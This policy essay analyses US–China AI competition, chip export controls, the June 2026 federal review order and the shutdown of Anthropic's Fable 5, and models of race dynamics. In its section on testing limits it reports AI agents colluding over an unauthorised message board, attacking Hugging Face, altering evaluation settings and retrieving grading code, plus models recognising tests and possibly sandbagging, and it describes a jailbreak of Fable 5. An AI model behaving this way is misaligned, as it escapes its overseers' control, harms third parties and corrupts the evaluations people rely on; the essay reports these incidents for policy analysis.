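Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12. CAISI and its British counterpart tested only its cyber abilities and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In their tests on 41 known flaws in browser software, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,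 2026).

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has some interest in finding that China is behind. However, it chose its tests before seeing V4 Pro's results. DeepSeek's founder has reportedly told investors that the lag is 12 to 18 months, longer than CAISI's estimate. All these figures predate OpenAI's Astra, so they may not describe the gap at the end of 2026.

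### Why the gap is smaller than the chips suggest

CAISI measured China's models as six to eight months behind those of the United States, a smaller gap than compute alone would predict. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much compute as China since 2022, and Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. A factor of 7.2 is 2.85 doublings, or about 26 months, so China would be more than two years behind if the ability of a country's models depended only on its compute.

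Some of the difference comes from how companies use their chips. A large share of American compute goes to serving customers, and several competing developers split much of the rest. Catching up also takes less compute, because a developer that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments that led to it.

Chinese engineers have also become good at designing models that need less compute. LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or word fragment) it processes. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. LongCat was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

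Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete the main training run of a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. A Chinese developer can wait 49 days, but the main run may use a fifth or less of the compute in a development programme, and most of the rest goes to experiments and smaller trial models. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many new ideas Chinese developers can try more than it limits their ability to train a large model.

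### What Chinese developers say about chips

Most Chinese developers who have spoken about the chip shortage say it hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could put a great deal of compute into next-generation research.

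Liang apparently went further in a meeting with investors in 2026. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had used about a twentieth of American companies' computing power to achieve comparable results.

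Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. However, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because online accounts of what Liang had told investors frustrated him. This suggests that at least some of the material is genuine.

If it is, Liang didn't blame export controls for everything. He said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. In a longer transcript, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he named another bottleneck, high-quality data labelled by people. He expected that work to take about a year, regardless of money or chips. He was also asking investors for money, so he had a reason to describe DeepSeek's weakness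 as a shortage of things that money buys.

In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells replacements for the restricted chips, so the complaints of companies that have to use its chips are better evidence of the controls' effect.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's early models

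DeepSeek's low-cost R1 model set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in January 2025, and some people took it as proof that clever engineering can make up for a lack of chips. Fan and Li still say it showed that Chinese companies could compete with Silicon Valley's best despite the restrictions.

Supporters of controls answer that DeepSeek made its efficiency gains on chips it had bought before the rules tightened. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and was legal to sell to China until October 2023. By then, Chinese customers had bought about 116,000 of them, according to ChinaTalk. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls was badly designed, but much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed, since DeepSeek already had the chips it needed.

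The two accounts lead to different predictions. If engineering can replace chips, DeepSeek should have kept pace with American developers after R1 and moved to Chinese hardware without much difficulty. If R1 depended on an old stock of chips, DeepSeek should have fallen behind as American companies built larger data centres, and kept looking for Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's record fits the second account better. It tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. V4 did not appear until April 2026, fifteen months after R1, and CAISI placed it eight months behind. R1 had come out about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, although nobody measured that gap the same way.

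The record of other Chinese developers is harder to reconcile with the view that chip controls slow Chinese AI. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within three months of DeepSeek's V4, and at least GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier than V4 was. DeepSeek also remains very efficient. V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them. So the controls may have slowed DeepSeek without producing the steadily widening gap between American and Chinese AI that their supporters expected.

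### How distillation confuses the measure

A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute and labelled data that went into that model. A six-month gap between American and Chinese models might therefore mean that chips matter little, or that they matter a great deal and Chinese developers are keeping the gap small by training on American models' answers.

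In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee that month. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had already denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text it used for the underlying model could contain some of those models' output. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's accusation by saying that Anthropic had itself taken training data without permission. His point about consistency is fair, but it is irrelevant to how much the copying helped.

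The number of exchanges doesn't settle that either. If each contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text Meituan used to train LongCat. But developers use this kind of material late in training, when a small set of very good examples can noticeably improve a model's reasoning or coding. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so distillation from Claude is a weak explanation for DeepSeek's progress. According to the unconfirmed transcript, Liang also had half of his core researchers labelling data, which he probably wouldn't have needed to do if copying American models were enough.

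Kimi K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation, as the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. American models refuse many requests to attack software, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about attacks than about ordinary programming. However, a company that focused on doing well on popular public tests would produce the same pattern.

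### What an informative test would look like

Comparing Chinese developers with one another would show the effect of chips more clearly than comparing China with the United States, which also differ in money, data and access to American models. Chinese developers hire from the same pool of engineers and have similar opportunities to distil American models, but their chips differ greatly. ByteDance has rented advanced Nvidia chips abroad, while Meituan trained LongCat on Chinese ones. If compute matters as much as Anthropic believes, developers with more of it should consistently do better on tests they have not seen, after allowing for spending on staff and data. LongCat's modest ranking, near small American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fits that prediction, but it is only one model.

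The tests should include tasks that American models refuse or cannot yet do, because distillation helps least with those. A Chinese model that kept up on these tasks would be much stronger evidence that the controls don't slow Chinese AI than one that did well on public coding tests.

The effect of the 16 November rules can also be measured from that date. Chips already in use will keep working, so any effect on new models would probably take a year or more to show. Both sides could predict now what CAISI's gap will be at the end of 2027. If China's compute fell further behind and American developers blocked most distillation, but the gap stayed at six to eight months, the argument that chip controls slow Chinese AI would be much weaker. If the gap grew to well over a year, and grew most for the developers that had relied on foreign chips, Huang's side would have to concede that the controls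 slow Chinese models, even if they also help Huawei. Huang's own forecast would be more credible if Huawei's output in 2028 were several times the 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Chinese memory.

None of these comparisons will work without better figures for rented compute. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves customers based in China, and none of them would say. If the gap stays small, researchers would need that figure to tell whether the controls failed to reduce China's compute or reduced it without slowing its models. The licence requirement for remote access in the House's final defence bill could provide part of this information, because cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department who their Chinese customers are and how much compute they want to rent.

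## What mandatory testing costs and what it catches

Opponents of mandatory testing say it would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Supporters say voluntary testing leaves too much to each company's judgement. The closest thing to a test of both claims came in June 2026, when the US government set up a voluntary review of new models, issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two of them, and asked OpenAI to hold back a release.

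### The order of 2 June

Federal testing was growing before the June order. In May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, reports more than 40 pre-release evaluations by the time of the order. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements.

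The White House first drafted an order that would have invited companies to hand over new models 90 days before launch. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). Companies reportedly feared that a long review would delay their products and stop them from sharing models with allied countries for testing. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (Washington Times, 2026). Musk's opposition is surprising because he had backed California's much stricter SB 1047 two years earlier.

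The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the period to 30 days. The review works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to measure a model's hacking abilities and decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
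3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside customers get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order's coverage depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

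Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. People briefed on White House meetings about the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, a term it does not clearly define. The federal review thus leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and a company outside the briefings cannot tell whether its next model is covered. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear officials are quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

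### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. Within two days researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards.

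*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

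At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used the same kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own employees in the United States. Freifeld reports that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence services in China or Russia getting the models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

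On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

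In the government's account, Anthropic released a model that it knew people could misuse and then refused to act. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," an official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials already distrusted the company. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

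Anthropic disputes both the danger and the lack of warning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company also says that the government had explicitly approved the launch.

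Anthropic has the better public evidence on the size of the flaw. It named the models that could do the same thing, so outsiders could check, while the 12 June letter gave no technical details. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and named CAISI as the body that does such work. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see which evaluation justified the order. Still, officials had to decide quickly about a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release without safeguards.

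The legal basis is also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds it plausible that export law covers a model's weights, but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but HSF Kramer notes that a customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued after its Canadian staff lost access.

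### Whether Anthropic had asked for this

Two days after the shutdown, *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic had got exactly what it wanted. Dario Amodei's essay, published that week, had said the government should be able to block a model if a third party found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas, including cyberattacks. In this case, Amazon was the third party and the risk was hacking. Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which Gyges thinks the courts already provide. Gyges suspects that Anthropic expected such rules to apply mostly to others.

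The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay allows a closer comparison.

| | Anthropic's framework | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A significant risk of catastrophic harm with safeguards in place, or a failure to complete the required evaluations | A risk that foreign military intelligence would use or obtain the models |
| Process | An agency reviews the developer's and evaluators' reports; in one version it must then ask a court to act | A letter with immediate effect and no review by other agencies |
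| Third-party assessment | A qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer, who publishes a review | A report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic; BIS says the government also made its own assessment |
| Appeal | A fast-track review by a court | An ordinary lawsuit, or negotiation |

Gyges is right that Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to stop a model, but wrong that the company had never proposed protections beyond existing law. One option in Anthropic's framework would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Kessler says the government relied on such an assessment for its decision in June. Another option would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. But legislators could "mix and match" these options, so Congress could follow the framework and still leave out the strongest protections.

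Gyges worries more broadly that officials will misuse any power to block a model. The events of June support that worry, but they also show that officials can misuse export law to block a model without any testing statute. A new law would restrain them only if it also limited the use of export controls to block models.

*Open platforms beat power plays* makes the related charge that a company marketing its product through fear raises the chance that the government will restrict it. The article quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman comparing Anthropic's warnings to selling bomb shelters to people you are about to bomb. Such marketing may help explain why officials were so alarmed, but a warning can be true even if it also helps sell a product.

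### What the delays cost

OpenAI's experience in June was closer to an ordinary review before release. At the government's request, it began on 26 June by giving its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration then approved a wider release, which began on 9 July.

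CAISI has measured recent Chinese models as six to eight months behind American ones. Taking the lower figure, the delays compare as follows:

| Delay | Length | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Review period in the abandoned draft order | 90 days | 50% |
| Longest review under the June order | 30 days | 17% |
| Fable 5 offline | About 19 days | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners | 13 days | 7% |

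These shares do not accumulate from one model to the next. If every American model comes out 30 days late but developers keep training new ones on schedule, a six-month lead in products shrinks to five months and stays there. It would keep shrinking only if the review also delayed work on the next model. Chinese developers that rely on distillation would lose time too.

A review can also overlap with the developer's own final tests. It then adds less than its full length to the schedule, provided the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

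The order against Anthropic threatened the American lead more directly than an ordinary pre-release test would, because it applied to the company's foreign employees, who could all keep working under such a test. Rozenshtein points out that a rule like the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it harder for American developers to hire from abroad.

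It also made American AI look unreliable. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. A foreign bank can plan for a model arriving a month late, but not for losing access to one in an evening. People who argue that America wins by spreading its technology therefore have more reason to fear sudden orders than a review with published rules and a fixed deadline.

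Direct testing costs seem small for a large developer. OpenAI's automated attempts to defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. An H100 is about three times as fast, so the same work would take roughly 220,000 H100-hours and cost $440,000 at $2 an hour. Those hours are about 0.3% of the computing time for a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Human testers cost more, but even 10,000 hours of expert work at $300 an hour would cost only $3 million.

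Making a model safe enough to pass costs far more than the test itself. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass those safeguards, a change it says has real downsides with customers. Requiring this work by law adds little burden for companies that would have done it anyway and puts the full burden on those that would have skipped it, where the public also benefits most.

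Official estimates of compliance costs do not fit frontier models well. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of meeting the rules for high-risk uses at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It assumed an average system worth about €170,000, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. California's SB 53 is also a poor guide to testing costs, because it requires disclosure and most leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. Illinois has now joined California and New York in passing a frontier model law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and a developer can reuse much of the same paperwork in each state.

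### What testers have found

The benefits are harder to measure. CAISI has done 40 evaluations, but that number doesn't measure how many dangers it has found. When a test works, the developer fixes the flaw and nobody sees the harm it would have caused.

The clearest public examples date from 2025. In May, the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in two products not yet released, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which could operate websites for its users. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company retrained its filters and changed product settings in response. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a trick on the model itself, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business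 day. But CAISI found them in the released version, so they are better evidence for expert outside testing than for testing before release.

Fable 5 is a less clear case. Although it had already undergone thousands of hours of testing, Amazon's researchers found a way past its safeguards within two days of its launch. Either the earlier testers missed something important, or they rightly treated weaknesses of this size as acceptable. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant, and the filter it later built does not change that.

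A mandatory test would therefore probably not have prevented the June dispute. Government testers had already examined Fable 5, and what officials and Anthropic lacked was an agreed standard for how much failure to accept. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a technique for bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow;
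- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Companies that sell the models would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government body would need to set the level at which a release must stop. But without such a scale, officials would have the same difficulty whether or not the law required testing.

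OpenAI's 13-day delay provides little evidence for or against a benefit. Before the preview, OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-5.6 could identify flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but could not turn them into a complete attack by itself. OpenAI's announcement does not name any danger that government testers discovered.

So far, voluntary testing has worked best with developers that wanted to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the government early access, and a legal duty to do so would not by itself have found more flaws in their models, but it would matter for a developer that declined. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict the models of a developer that stayed out of the June process, and that the industry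 was now aware of this. The review is therefore legally voluntary but backed by the threat of restrictions, and no published rule specifies what would trigger them. A mandatory test could replace that threat with known conditions, and could also cover open-weight models, which the White House chose to leave out.

### What a test before release can miss

Some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model said it suspected a test about 13% of the time in one large set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to such suspicions, misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests.

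The problem is smaller for tests of ability, since a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. But a model that suspects it is being tested could fail on purpose. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 announcement that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". Testers can reduce the uncertainty by making the tasks more realistic and by first training a copy of the model on them to bring out abilities it would not otherwise show. Both take time, which makes a short legal deadline harder to meet.

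There are also too few qualified testers. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a "mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", though it would give developers only six months to engage an evaluator. It suggests that companies pay into a common fund and that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that developers can't choose the most lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says in its annotated version of OpenAI's June blueprint that most of what the plan depends on has yet to be built. A testing law that took effect before enough evaluators existed would lead to either long queues or careless approvals. The June order against Anthropic temporarily worsened the shortage, because its ban on foreign users also shut out foreign safety institutes, including the British one that had helped test Fable.

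Tests before release also come too late for harm that a model does while in use inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

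Nolan reports that in August Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1.

In all these cases, testing caused the harm. Testers have to give a model tools and often remove its safeguards to see what it can do, so a law requiring more tests would create more chances for an accident. Outside evaluators might have weaker security than the developers. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect any model they receive with reduced safeguards. It would also require developers to report every six months on the risks of their models, including much riskier ones that they use only internally. Those reports would not have stopped the agents in July, but better isolation of the test network might have, along with staff or software watching the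 agents closely enough to shut them down.

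## Whether chip controls make safety easier or the race worse

Testing takes time, and chip controls affect how long American developers have before Chinese developers catch up. People disagree about whether the two policies therefore help each other. Anthropic argues that they do, because chip controls create a lead and American developers can use part of that lead for testing. In May 2026, it wrote that the present task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

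Critics reply that chip controls and talk of winning push both countries to hurry. They argue that officials who believe they are in a race will see every safety rule as a handicap, and that a government that loses access to chips has more reason to fear falling behind.

Others think the two policies barely affect each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures campaigners ask for would slow America by perhaps 1% to 2%, while its advantage in compute is about tenfold. A 2% loss would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8 times. If compute doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, American developers would make up that loss in about eight days. The estimate seems reasonable for the money and chips that testing uses, but a developer waiting for a test result loses the same number of days however many chips it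 owns.

### What a 30-day test does to an eight-month lead

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what it is allowed to do in the meantime. Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every four months and a Chinese developer matches each one eight months later. A new law then requires a 30-day test before every release, while the Chinese developer keeps to its old schedule.

If the test delays only the release, the American developer trains its next model while testers examine the current one. Every model reaches customers a month late, so the developer's lead in released products falls from eight months to seven and stays there, while its lead in internal models remains eight months.

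If the developer can't start its next training run until the test ends, the delays add up. The second model starts a month late and then waits another month for its own test, so it comes out two months late. The third comes out three months late, and so on.

| Model released under the law | Lead if the test delays only release | Lead if it also delays the next training run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 months | 7 months |
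| Second | 7 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 7 months | 4 months |
| Eighth | 7 months | None |

In the worse case, the lead disappears after 40 months. This assumes the Chinese developer doesn't rely on distillation, because if it did, it would slow down too.

Most testing proposals would delay only releases. Two of Amodei's November principles, the speed limit on self-improvement and the pacing of the whole industry, would delay development itself. The claim that safety rules would lead to losing the race is therefore much closer to the truth for those two principles than for an ordinary pre-release test.

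### Why a lead has to be spent

Suppose there is no testing law, and tighter chip controls lengthen the American lead from 8 months to 14. If American developers still finish a model every four months, safety researchers have the same four months to study each one. The first model that could escape its developer's control appears on the same date as it would with an 8-month lead. The longer lead reduces that danger only if developers use it, for example by taking six months over each model instead of four. They would then lose two months of their lead with each model, so a 14-month lead would last for seven models.

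A longer lead helps in one way even if nobody slows down. When an American model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, banks and hospitals can use it to repair their systems before a Chinese open-weight model with the same ability appears. The benefit is limited to models that don't exist yet because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls "cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that are already trained".

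Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put numbers on the argument with a mathematical model of two countries. The country behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

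T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. That implies a u of about 3.9, which means the follower gets roughly 80% of its progress from diffusion. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests.

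Gan then simulated the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

| Scenario | Leader's pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | None | 80% |
| The leader pauses and does safety research | 12 months | 29% |
| Hardware limits halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 12 months | 28% |
| The same limits, and the leader uses all the time they add | 13.4 months | 24% |
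| Ideas spread half as fast, and the leader uses all the added time | 15.2 months | 18% |

Hardware limits lower the risk by one percentage point if the leader's pause stays the same length, and by five points if the leader extends its pause by the extra six weeks. Slowing the spread of ideas lowers the risk more, which supports Amodei's emphasis on protecting research secrets and preventing distillation.

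The direction of these results is more informative than their size, because the starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement and Gan presents it as a scenario. They also assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the process. If the follower's development continues to the end, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Anthropic's argument therefore also requires the country that finishes first to have some way to protect everyone from the one that finishes second.

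In another of Gan's simulations, a rule that slowed the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling raised the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule slowed the leader mostly near the end, when models were most dangerous, and the unrestrained follower caught up. A testing law that applied only when a model looked dangerous could have a similar effect if it stopped training as well as release.

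### Competition among American companies

If American companies are racing one another, they will not use even a long lead over China to slow down. Gan (2026) modelled three such companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each keeps the commercial gain from moving faster but bears only part of the added risk, so they complete in 18 months what would take them 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to research. When one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly follow.

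Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less in this model when speed isn't limited. If every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with a risk of 4% under the common rule. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to lower some risks without slowing the race.

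This supports Anthropic's view that chip controls need a domestic law alongside them, but in Gan's model the most important law is one on the pace of AI development. Pre-release testing would not change the incentive to race if every company passed on schedule.

Companies may also hold back without a law if they are frightened enough of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the better model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would end both companies' profits. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low, but racing is no longer stable when the risk is high, because each company does better by holding back. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, so each company's choice depends heavily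 on what it expects the other to do.

In the restrained outcome, the company ahead advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Anthropic hopes the United States will use its lead in roughly this way. But two companies that are tied can also pause together, so companies do not have to race just because the gap between them is narrow. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

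They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable models, because a company that abandons restraint can build a large lead before its rival notices. Mandatory testing could help if it covered models that companies use only internally. But American evaluators could not inspect Chinese companies' internal models, so an American law would solve the problem only among American developers.

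### Whether talk of winning starts a race

None of these formal models can test the critics' main claim. Gan's two-country simulations take China's research programme as given, so a chip ban slows the programme but never makes the Chinese government more determined. The evidence on that effect comes from what governments say and do.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing could leave the United States behind a rival, start a war, or cause humans to lose control of AI. War could start because AI systems are harder to measure than missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance of power or fear that it is about to shift. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but warn that it could be provoked to start by American policy, such as a congressional commission's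 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries that drop safety rules to get ahead accept "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the clearest sign that China isn't racing at full speed is Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of the H200, which is better than the available Chinese chips. That decision is hard to reconcile with an all-out race for the best model, but it would also make sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants to build up its own chip industry first. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in the wide use of AI than in human-level AI, but says Chinese companies are working hard on efficiency to keep pace with American ones. Those companies also want American chips, so they may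 be racing even if their government is not.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorses President Trump's view that whoever wins at AI wins overall. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage, each government would have a reason to race regardless of what the other said. Changing the rhetoric would then do little good without an agreement that both sides could verify.

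The best evidence for critics of chip controls is that fear of losing the lead over China helped shorten the White House's planned review of new models in 2026. But the same administration had recently relaxed chip controls, so the episode is much stronger evidence against rhetoric about winning the AI race than against the controls themselves. A government can restrict chips for military reasons without urging its own developers to hurry.

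### China's own rules before release

China already reviews many AI products before public release, although opponents of mandatory testing often say that it would bind only Americans. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Public-facing services must also follow rules on content, data, privacy, labelling and incident handling. Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and that products must display their filing numbers.

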